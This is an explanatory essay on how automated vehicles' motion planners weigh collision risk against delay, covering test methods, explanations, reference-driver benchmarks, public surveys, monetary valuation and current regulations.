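A tester without access to the cost function can build two scenes that differ in a single feature, run the car through both, and compare its speed and the gaps it leaves. One pair might differ only in whether the road user ahead is a cyclist or a small car, and another only in whether the automated car carries a passenger. If the empty car brakes harder for a pedestrian, its planner probably limits braking to keep passengers comfortable. If the empty car drives closer to a wall to give a cyclist more room, the planner trades the cyclist's safety against the passenger's. If the car drives the same way with and without a passenger, the planner may ignore passengers or always assume that someone is aboard.

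A test like this could settle whether the car in Google's patent moves away from a truck and towards a small car to protect everyone or only its own occupants. A tester could replace the truck with a cyclist. A planner that minimises everyone's risk should then move away from the cyclist, while one that minimises only its occupants' risk should move towards the cyclist, because a collision with the small car would hurt them more.

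The gaps will vary from run to run because sensor readings and predictions do. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, 50 runs of each scene are more than enough to detect a 30-centimetre difference between the gaps for a cyclist and a car. Reliably detecting a 5-centimetre difference takes about 560 runs of each scene.

A cyclist also differs from a car in width, mass and predictability, so a wider gap could come from the harm model, a fixed margin or a wider prediction curve. A tester with a simulator can narrow this down by giving the planner a perfect list of the objects around it, then repeating the test with simulated sensor data. A difference that appears only in the second test comes from perception.

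The result depends on the choice of scenes. On a wide road, the car may leave everyone two metres of space, and the test will show no difference. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026), the data scientist Feng Guo calls the choice of scenarios one of the key questions. The university's researchers estimate that traditional testing could take decades. Paired scenes need far fewer miles but can reveal only differences that someone thought to look for. Few testers would have compared pedestrians with their legs together and apart before Khoshkdahan's study found that detectors treat them differently.

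### Finding the exchange rate from the car's choices

A tester can measure a tradeoff by varying how much the car would gain from a maneuver until the planner's choice changes. Suppose the car is behind a cyclist and will turn off the road further on. Moving the turn-off changes how many seconds the car would save by passing her. If passing adds 0.0002 to the collision probability and the car passes only when that saves more than 2 seconds, the implied exchange rate is 0.0002 / 2, or 0.0001 per second. That is one expected collision per 10,000 seconds saved, as in the earlier example with weights of 1 and 10,000.

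One flip isn't enough to identify the kind of planner, because quite different designs can flip at the same point. The table shows how much time a pass must save before each of four planners takes it, assuming that waiting carries no risk:

| Added collision probability | Weighted sum | Squared delay penalty | Weighted sum with a risk threshold of 0.0003 | Safety always first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
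| 0.0001 | 1 s | 1.4 s | 1 s | never |
| 0.0002 | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | never |
| 0.0004 | 4 s | 2.8 s | never | never |

A tester who tried only the middle row could not tell the first three planners apart. They differ in the bottom row, so the test needs passes with different levels of risk.

The tester also needs an independent estimate of the risk each pass adds, which is probably the hardest number to get right. If the planner underestimates that risk, the tester will infer too low a collision weight, as also happens with human drivers who misjudge the danger. The measured exchange rate still describes the danger to the cyclist correctly, because it includes the planner's mistake. But an engineer correcting the car's behaviour needs to know whether to change the weight or the risk estimate.

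### Why behaviour cannot fix the weights

More tests narrow the range of possible weights but never leave only one set. Multiplying every weight by ten changes no decision, and neither does doubling the weight on a cyclist's risk while halving the estimate of that risk. Tests also can't separate the effects of terms that always change together. If every wait in the test also involves one episode of hard braking, the flip at 2 seconds fits both a delay weight of 1 with no braking penalty and a delay weight of 0.5 with a braking penalty of 1. To tell these two apart, the tester needs a scene in which the car waits without braking hard.

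Some differences between reward functions can't affect the best way to drive. A designer could add points for every metre of progress and take them all back at the end of the drive, whether the car has arrived, crashed or stayed put, so that they add nothing to any drive's total. Knox and colleagues recommend shaping methods with this property, called policy invariance, because they can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. This property also means that nobody can tell from a perfectly trained planner's driving whether its designers used such points.

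Even the exact weights would not prove what the designers wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a reward function as evidence of the designer's aims and interpret it in light of the scenes the designer had in mind. A collision weight that an engineer tuned on motorways is weak evidence of how much danger to a cyclist that engineer would accept.

A regulator can object to a 30-centimetre gap without knowing the planner's true weights. Uncertainty about the weights matters when someone uses the test results to predict how the car will drive in new scenes, because planners that behave the same way in every tested scene can behave differently in an untested one.

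### Comparing the chosen path with a rejected one

Another approach is to ask why the car did one thing and not another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton's observation that every "why" question has an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why a vehicle took road A wants to know what would have happened on another road. According to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), software usually has to construct a hypothetical plan that includes B to answer "why A rather than B?" For the overtaking car, the software could add a constraint that keeps the car behind the cyclist, plan again and compare the two plans.

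With the figures from the first overtaking example and a penalty of 5 per second of delay, the explanation might read: "The car crossed the centre line rather than waiting because this saved 10 seconds. It added 43 millionths to the total collision risk: 4 for the cyclist, 20 for the oncoming driver and 19 for the passenger." A reader learns how much risk the planner accepted to save 10 seconds, and who bore it, without seeing the weights. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) describes how to generate such explanations for a mobile robot that weighs travel time against collisions and driving intrusively through areas with people.

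People seem to find such explanations useful. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tested theirs on 100 online participants and found that the explanations improved understanding and trust and reduced mental effort. Trust is a doubtful goal, though, because a good explanation should make people trust a car less if it passes cyclists too closely.

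A manufacturer could make a close pass look cautious by choosing a reckless path as the rejected alternative, so an investigator should be able to choose the alternative instead. A network that outputs a single trajectory may have no rejected path to compare. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) lists contrastive methods for neural networks, including one that needs only a model's output probabilities, but that method explains a model's classifications rather than its choice of trajectory.

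### Logging the rejected paths

After a crash, investigators can compare the alternatives the planner actually considered only if the car has stored them. A planner that scores 500 candidate paths ten times a second produces 18 million an hour, or about 1.4 gigabytes at 80 bytes each. Most are near-duplicates, so the car could keep three from each cycle: the path it chose, the path with the lowest total risk, and the path with the lowest risk for the most endangered person. Those take up about 9 megabytes an hour. For each path, the log should list the delay and every person's estimated risk.

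Such a log could have helped explain some of Waymo's recalls. In the recall over closed freeway lanes, a log that listed the construction zone and a safe path around it would have shown that the planner's priorities were at fault. If the zone was missing from the log, the software had failed to recognise it. In the recall over the flooded road, the log would have shown whether the planner had evaluated stopping and what cost it had assigned to that option.

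A log of this kind leaves out anyone the detector missed and any path the planner never generated, and its risk figures may be wrong. Investigators would also need the sensor recordings so that they could recalculate the risks with better software. An operator could use the same logs without waiting for a crash, by adding up the extra risk its cars took over a month and the time they saved.

### Commonsense tests

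An ordinary driving test checks a few manoeuvres and relies on the driver's common sense for the rest. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues argued in 2021 that automated vehicles shouldn't be assumed to have common sense, and proposed checking for it as part of testing whether they follow the rules of the road. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas*, they want the vehicles to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

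This list covers things that a crash count misses. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot would do poorly on predictability, even if its sensors had measured the gap perfectly. If "uniform" means treating similar cases alike, paired scenes are a natural way to test it.

The six qualities can conflict, however, and the list doesn't specify how much of one is worth giving up for another. In the scene with the cyclist fixing a puncture, examiners would probably fail a car that waits behind her for an hour, which isn't reasonable, or one that squeezes past with half a metre to spare, which isn't safe. But they might pass both a car that leaves 1.2 metres and one that leaves 1.5, even though the smaller gap could injure more cyclists over millions of passes. A commonsense test is therefore good at catching absurd priorities but can easily miss a small bias that affects every trip.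 The result also depends on the examiners' own sense of what is reasonable, since people who mostly drive may judge a close pass differently from people who mostly cycle.

### Comparing the car with a reference driver

A reference driver is a computer model of a competent human driver. A tester puts the model and the automated car into the same simulated traffic conflict and checks whether the car does at least as well. Testers don't have to agree first on how to weigh one value against another, but the model also contains tradeoffs.

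UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, includes two such models to help decide whether a "competent and careful" driver could have prevented a crash, for example when another car cuts in. The driver in the first model notices the other car when it strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, needs another 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, note that the regulation gives no reasons for these values, although a separate document from the Japanese car industry gives some background. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by a metre for every extra tenth of a second of reaction time, so if the modelled driver is slower, more crashes count as unpreventable.

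Olleja and colleagues tried both models on 38 near-crashes recorded on US roads, in which another car cut in and the human driver braked in time. The first model generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three of the 38. The second braked much earlier than they had, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements. A car could therefore do better than the first model and still do worse than the human drivers. The sample favours the humans because it includes only drivers who avoided a crash, but only slightly, since just three of the 685 events it was drawn from were crashes.

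Waymo (2026) introduced a more elaborate model, ReD (Reference Driver), in June. The company's earlier model focused on when an attentive driver would react, while ReD also predicts whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both. Waymo says ReD represents a careful and competent driver, and uses it to assess how well its own software avoids crashes.

The research behind ReD shows how many choices such a benchmark contains. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that simulates several possible futures and picks the plan with the best combined score. The score is in effect another cost function, and it rewards keeping to the desired speed, staying in lane, braking and steering gently, avoiding collisions or making them less severe, and keeping a safety margin. The researchers adjusted the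 model's parameters by hand until it drove like people in two kinds of conflict, and it matched people well in a third without further changes. When the vehicle ahead stops suddenly, the model tends to brake at low speeds and swerve at higher ones, because the score penalizes a large loss of speed more than leaving the lane. On a real road, that swerve could shift the danger to someone in the next lane.

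A model that matches human drivers also reproduces their failures. In one test, an oncoming car veered towards the model, which crashed in 82% of runs. Most of the people in the original experiment had crashed too. When Schumann and colleagues had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. In another test, a car turned into the model's path without giving way, and the two often collided, partly because the model assumes that other drivers follow the rules. Without that assumption, it avoided nearly every crash but was overcautious in ordinary traffic. The designers' assumption about how much a careful driver trusts others therefore helps determine which crashes the benchmark treats as unavoidable.

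Each of the three tests involved one other vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. An automated car could match the model in all three tests and still routinely pass cyclists too closely, because an ordinary close pass is not the kind of emergency they cover.

Regulators have not settled on one model of the reference driver. In guidance on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page, the UN asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" standard, and does not presume that any one approach is better. Britain has written a similar standard into law, but research for its Department for Transport found that the standard lacks a clear definition. This flexibility leaves room for better models later, but it also lets a company pick the reference driver that its own cars can most easily beat.

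### Disclosure, trade secrets and gaming

Most of these tests work better when the developer discloses more. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes documents that record the choices behind a reward function. It observes that trial and error can produce several workable versions, each reflecting a different view of the designer's role, so a report should explain the final choice as well as give the numbers. Details can be missing even when nobody is keeping them secret. Nine of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely left out part of the problem description, though they were academic publications meant to help other researchers.

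Companies have a fair claim to keep their prediction networks, training data and planning code private, because these are expensive to develop and a competitor could use them. The case for hiding the resulting tradeoffs is much weaker. Anyone with a camera can measure how much room a robotaxi leaves cyclists, so publishing the average gap gives little away. The same goes for the extra risk its planner accepts per second saved. A company could publish these results and show the full formula only to a regulator or an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The public would have to trust the regulator or laboratory, but could still check the published gaps on the street.

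Secrecy also makes the tests harder to judge. Schumann and colleagues could not meaningfully compare their model with driveBOT, a commercial model, because too little information was available about how driveBOT works. Waymo has released the research code for its model under a licence that permits research and teaching but not commercial use, so outsiders can at least examine the model's assumptions.

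The best argument against full disclosure is that developers could game the test. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a regulator publishes the exact scenes in a test, a developer can train a planner to leave cyclists 1.5 metres in those scenes without changing how it drives elsewhere. Keeping the whole test secret would prevent this, but developers could not challenge an unfair scene and cyclists could not check whether the test includes them. A regulator could instead publish the types of scene and the pass marks, vary the details for every test and release the exact scenes afterwards. It should also compare the results with measurements from real roads. If a car leaves cyclists 1.5 metres in the test and 1 metre on the street, either its developers tuned it for the test or the test left out something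 that matters.

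## Who should set the tradeoffs, and by what method

Tests can measure how much risk a car imposes on a cyclist for each second it saves. Deciding whether that risk is too high is a value judgement, which engineers have so far mostly made by adjusting the numbers in the cost function until the vehicle drove acceptably. Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights in their planner to be set by social consensus, but someone still has to find out what that consensus is or choose the weights without one.

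### Asking people where the car should drive

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 scenes and could move the car sideways in 99 steps. The chance of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose ever more steeply towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The scenes varied in how many people the neighbouring cars carried, whether the road user on the right was a cyclist, and whether the self-driving car was empty or had the participant inside.

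A planner that only tried to avoid collisions would always stay midway between the neighbouring cars. Participants put the empty car there, on average, when each neighbouring car carried one person. When one carried more, they moved the empty car away from it and closer to the other. Each additional person in the fuller car shifted the average position by about 2.2 steps, so five people got nearly 9 steps more room than one person.

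When participants imagined themselves in the self-driving car, the shift was 1.6 steps per person, or about 6.5 steps for five people instead of one. The two results did not differ statistically significantly. These participants accepted a higher chance of dying themselves to make the deadlier crash less likely. They seem to have understood this, because 99 of 108 people in a follow-up study knew that the middle was safest for the car they were in.

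Participants saw the collision probabilities as red bars rather than numbers, so the survey can't show how much extra risk they accepted, and nobody can convert 6.5 steps into a cost weight. Today's planners also can't apply the participants' clearest preference, because a car has no data on how many people are in the vehicle next to it. Krügel and Uhl suggest that connected vehicles could share this information.

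The answers may also reflect local driving habits. Participants left the fuller car about 3.6 steps less room when it was on the right. In a preprint of the study, Krügel and Uhl (2022) suggest that this may come from the German rule that drivers in a traffic jam leave a lane for emergency vehicles to the right of the leftmost lane. If so, a programmer who copied the average positions into a planner would treat a driving habit as a view about risk.

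The sample was representative of Germany by age, gender and federal state. But according to the preprint, only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered both control questions correctly. The other 56% may weigh risks differently, and these cars affect their safety just as much.

Krügel and Uhl (2025) found similar preferences in a larger study, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, which tested almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of a crash as well as its probability. Participants in no country gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability would explain. These results support a planner that counts everyone's expected harm, but give little support for adding a bonus for cyclists.

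*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no single moral framework for these decisions is universally accepted. This is compatible with the survey results, because people can agree on how much room a car should leave without agreeing on why.

### Approving of a car and buying it

People may approve of a car that they wouldn't want to own. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save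 more people.

Participants were happy for other people to have the self-sacrificing cars. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer would rather have one that doesn't. Governments could require every car to minimise deaths, but in the last survey such a rule cut the median likelihood of buying one from 59 to 21. If the rule delayed the adoption of safer cars, the delay could cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

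Krügel and Uhl argue that this dilemma eases when people face a small risk instead of certain death, and report that it disappeared in all eight countries of the later study. People are plausibly more generous when they will probably survive. But the German survey asked participants where the car ought to drive, not which car they would buy. The American participants also answered that kind of question generously, approving of the sacrifice even when they imagined a family member in the car, but became reluctant when they thought about buying one.

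The German result therefore doesn't show that customers would choose a car that accepts more risk to protect others. Krügel and Uhl propose a stricter test in which participants lose money whenever "their" car crashes. The dilemma may also matter less for robotaxis, whose passengers choose a ride by price and waiting time and rarely know how the planner weighs their safety.

### Whether public opinion should count

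Much of the argument about public opinion concerns the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Harris (2019) argues in *The Immoral Machine* that even if most people would have a car spare one group and hit another, their agreement does not make it morally permissible to program the car that way.

Krügel's (2024) dissertation collects related objections to relying on surveys. Surveys record preferences but not the arguments for them, and some preferences may be racist. Most participants also have little experience of automated cars and may change their minds after sharing the road with them.

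Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) agree in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that a majority can be wrong. As Hölzer explains in his review, they think a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. If these leave the matter open, they use human rights as a tie-breaker.

Age is an example of a disputed tradeoff. In the Moral Machine, people strongly preferred to save the young, but in a smaller study that offered the option of treating everyone equally, 61.1% chose it. Moral theories also conflict, since a utilitarian would count the years of life a child has left, while a follower of Kant would refuse to rank people by age. The right not to suffer discrimination settles the dispute in favour of ignoring age.

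Hölzer likes the method but finds the balancing of preferences against theories underspecified. He also thinks the authors misread a figure from the smaller study. They report that 81.6% of participants wanted to save as many lives as possible even when they could choose equal treatment. As Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data, 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save more lives. If he is right, the book loses much of the evidence for what it calls perhaps its most important finding. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but anyone can check this claim against the data.

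The same study shows how much survey results depend on the available answers. When participants had to choose, 79.7% preferred to save people of high social status, but only 12.7% did when they were also offered an equal-treatment option. The German survey on safety distances largely avoids this problem, because its middle position was a neutral answer and participants still moved away from it.

Harris is right that a majority can't make it acceptable to endanger a minority. Even if most people drive and would rather not wait behind cyclists, that doesn't entitle them to pass closely. But someone has to decide whether a car leaves a cyclist 1.2 or 1.5 metres, and his objection doesn't settle who. An engineer has no better claim to make that choice than the people who share the road. Rights could set limits that no majority may cross, and the public could choose within those limits.

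Experts surveyed in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) consistently stressed reducing risk and protecting vulnerable road users. According to the study, staying behind another vehicle may be safe at first but can become dangerous if the car hesitates too long. These are good reasons to include certain terms in a cost function, but someone still has to choose the weights.

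A survey meant to set weights would have to ask about consequences. For example, it could ask whether a city's robotaxis should wait an average of five seconds longer behind cyclists if that would prevent two serious injuries a year. People could answer this without knowing what a cost function is, and an engineer could convert their answers into an exchange rate between delay and injuries.

### Putting a price on a collision

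Governments already weigh safety against time and money when they decide whether to build a safer junction. Many use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

That is the US Department of Transportation's current figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million in the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which used a base year of 2012, and it has since risen with prices and incomes. According to *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, the department also has values for injuries and travel time.

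Knox and colleagues suggest that a planner's score measure the expected financial gain or loss to everyone affected by a drive, with outcomes such as injuries converted into money. All the terms would then have the same unit, so designers could add them up without separate weights. Knox and colleagues know of no other work that uses money as the training objective for automated driving.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that an hour of travel time is worth $20 and 2% of collisions with cyclists are fatal (both figures are invented). Counting deaths alone, each collision costs an average of $284,000, as much as 14,200 hours of travel. If each second of delay has a weight of 1, the collision weight would have to be about 51 million instead of the 10,000 used in the overtaking example. The close pass that added 0.0002 to the collision probability would then be worth taking only if it saved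 nearly three hours.

The main advantage of this method is that anyone can look up the official figure and dispute it. But the figure is partly a policy choice. In April 2024 another US agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, published guidance that doubled the value for people under 18. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing weak evidence, a mismatch with other federal guidance and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026). A planner that used the agency's values would then have halved the weight it gave to a child's life, even though the risks on the road were the same.

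Some outcomes are also hard to put a number on. Knox and colleagues point out that breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, lost time or even prison, and there is no obvious way to add these up. A planner whose cost function counted only the penalties would break the law whenever the passenger's saved time was worth more than the expected penalty.

A more serious objection is that a total doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Suppose a change to a fleet's planner saves its passengers $1 million worth of time a year and adds $900,000 worth of expected injuries to cyclists. The total improves by $100,000, so a designer who goes by the total would adopt the change, but the cyclists receive none of the benefit. Koopman and Widen criticise this kind of narrow focus on net risk and argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria at once, including avoiding negligent driving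 and limiting the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups. A designer could combine the two approaches by using money to weigh a passenger's time against everyone's safety, while rejecting any change that makes cyclists or pedestrians less safe.

### Letting the passenger choose

In 2017 the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor discussed an "ethical knob", a setting that would let passengers decide how an automated car should act in an unavoidable crash. The settings would range from putting other people's lives first to putting the passenger's first, with everyone counted equally in the middle. Human drivers already make such choices, and the knob would leave the decision and its burden with the person in the car. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of a car's moral rules is to blame for the results.

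The American purchase survey suggests that many people, if they could choose their car's tradeoff, would favor its passengers. In ordinary driving, that choice could resemble Geisslinger's selfish planner, which made its passengers slightly safer at the expense of vulnerable road users, who would have no say in the setting.

If every passenger did the same, each would also face other cars set to favor their own passengers. Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that are sensible for each person leave everyone worse off. They concluded that governments should require the same setting for all. Such a requirement could meet the resistance Bonnefon and colleagues found, although people may accept a rule about small risks more easily than one about certain death.

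Passenger settings would be better suited to tradeoffs that mainly affect the passenger. For instance, someone who gets carsick could accept a longer trip in return for gentler turns. But even comfort settings can endanger others, since a car that brakes more gently takes longer to stop. The designer would therefore have to set limits on the risk to other people first and let the passenger choose only within them.

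### Designing with the people affected

Value-sensitive design is a method for building people's values into technology from the start. Designers identify who will use a product or be affected by it, find out what matters to them, turn this into technical requirements, and repeat the process after seeing the result.

In 2018 Thornton and colleagues, in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, applied a modified version of value sensitive design to a car approaching a crosswalk that is partly hidden from view. They started from values such as safety, legality and mobility and used them to design a speed controller that brakes or accelerates according to the estimated probability that a pedestrian is crossing. They presented this as a first iteration.

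The method is good at finding interests that a cost function leaves out. A wheelchair user might explain that a parked van hides her for longer than it hides a standing adult, or a blind pedestrian might say that a silent car creeping forward is frightening. An engineer could easily miss these things in a simulation.

But agreeing on the values doesn't settle the weights. Suppose the car can approach the crosswalk at 50 or 30 km/h. With half a second to react and firm braking, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h. Driving the last 40 metres at the lower speed adds about two seconds to the trip. Everyone in a workshop may value both safety and mobility and still disagree about whether to accept that delay at every such crosswalk.

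The result also depends on who takes part. A company that invites ten commuters and one cyclist will probably hear more about delays than about close passes, and it can ignore what it hears. The participants would have more influence if they could see how the finished planner drives, compare that with what they asked for, and publish their disagreement. A regulator, rather than the company, could choose the participants.

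### What laws and official guidelines require

The public, economists and affected groups can all propose a tradeoff, but only a law can make a company adopt it. Existing rules cover whom a car may endanger in some detail, but include very little on how much danger is acceptable to save time.

The European Commission's expert group made 20 non-binding recommendations in 2020. Krügel and Uhl highlight two: cars should adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, and designers should recognise that ordinary driving continuously distributes risk. The group also recommended auditing algorithms and making their decisions less opaque.

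Germany's 2017 ethics code is advisory too. It forbids distinctions based on personal features and forbids sacrificing people who had no part in creating a risk. It also recommends that guidance on programming automated vehicles be as open to the public as possible. The Bavarian research institute bidt notes that existing guidelines and laws protect third parties and vulnerable road users.

Germany put some of these ideas into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. As Hölzer summarises section 1e, the car's accident-avoidance system must avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, it must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. So a planner may not swerve towards an older person to spare a younger one, but this rule doesn't prohibit slowing down for children in ordinary traffic.

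The act's wording still leaves most of the tradeoff open. Planners with collision weights of 10,000 and 51 million both reduce harm compared with a planner that ignores harm. Paulo and Kirchmair recognise the general problem and argue that regulation "needs to talk to code", meaning that machines need more precise instructions than human drivers.

In August 2022, the European Union followed Germany with Regulation 2022/1426, which Kirchmair describes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. The regulation bans putting passengers' lives above those of people outside the vehicle, and it suggests a benchmark for fully automated vehicles of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Because the benchmark is public, it is easier to debate than a hidden weight, but it counts all deaths together.

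UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping sets some tradeoffs in numbers. At 60 km/h, for example, a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle in front. Hölzer lists three conditions under which the car may swerve in an emergency. The manoeuvre must be at least as safe for the car's occupants and other road users as braking would be, it must not cause another collision in the car's predicted path, and it must not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

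The first condition can apply to everyone's combined risk or to each person's risk. Suppose swerving lowers a pedestrian's risk by 10 units and raises the passenger's by 1. A manufacturer that added up the risks would let the car swerve, while one that checked each person separately would make it brake. Hölzer thinks braking should be the default in crash scenarios, because a car can't yet predict the consequences of swerving well enough.

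Japanese guidance gives more weight to who caused the danger. Under IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, if a person suddenly dashes in front of a car and the car can save them only by endangering its occupant or a pedestrian standing on the pavement, the occupant's or pedestrian's life comes first. The German code also protects uninvolved people, but it arguably wouldn't give the car's occupant the same protection, because the occupant helped create the risk by travelling.

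Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how each approved vehicle drives. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* considers this a good basis for solving the liability problem. The act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Neither aim protects any one group separately, but ministers must consult organisations that represent road users, so cyclists and pedestrians have a formal chance to ask for separate limits.

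None of these rules makes a company publish its cost weights:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure of weights or thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's report | Advisory | Recommends audits and less opacity |
| German ethics code | Advisory | Asks for public guidance on programming |
| German Road Traffic Act | In force | Technical documents go to the authority; no duty to publish weights |
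| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Safety targets go to the authority; no duty to publish weights |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Sets some distances itself; no duty to publish weights |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | Law, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 | No duty in the act to publish weights |

An authority may learn a good deal about a planner from the manufacturer's safety documents, but those documents needn't express its tradeoffs as an exchange rate. Even a diligent official could therefore approve a car without seeing how many seconds of delay its planner weights the same as one collision.
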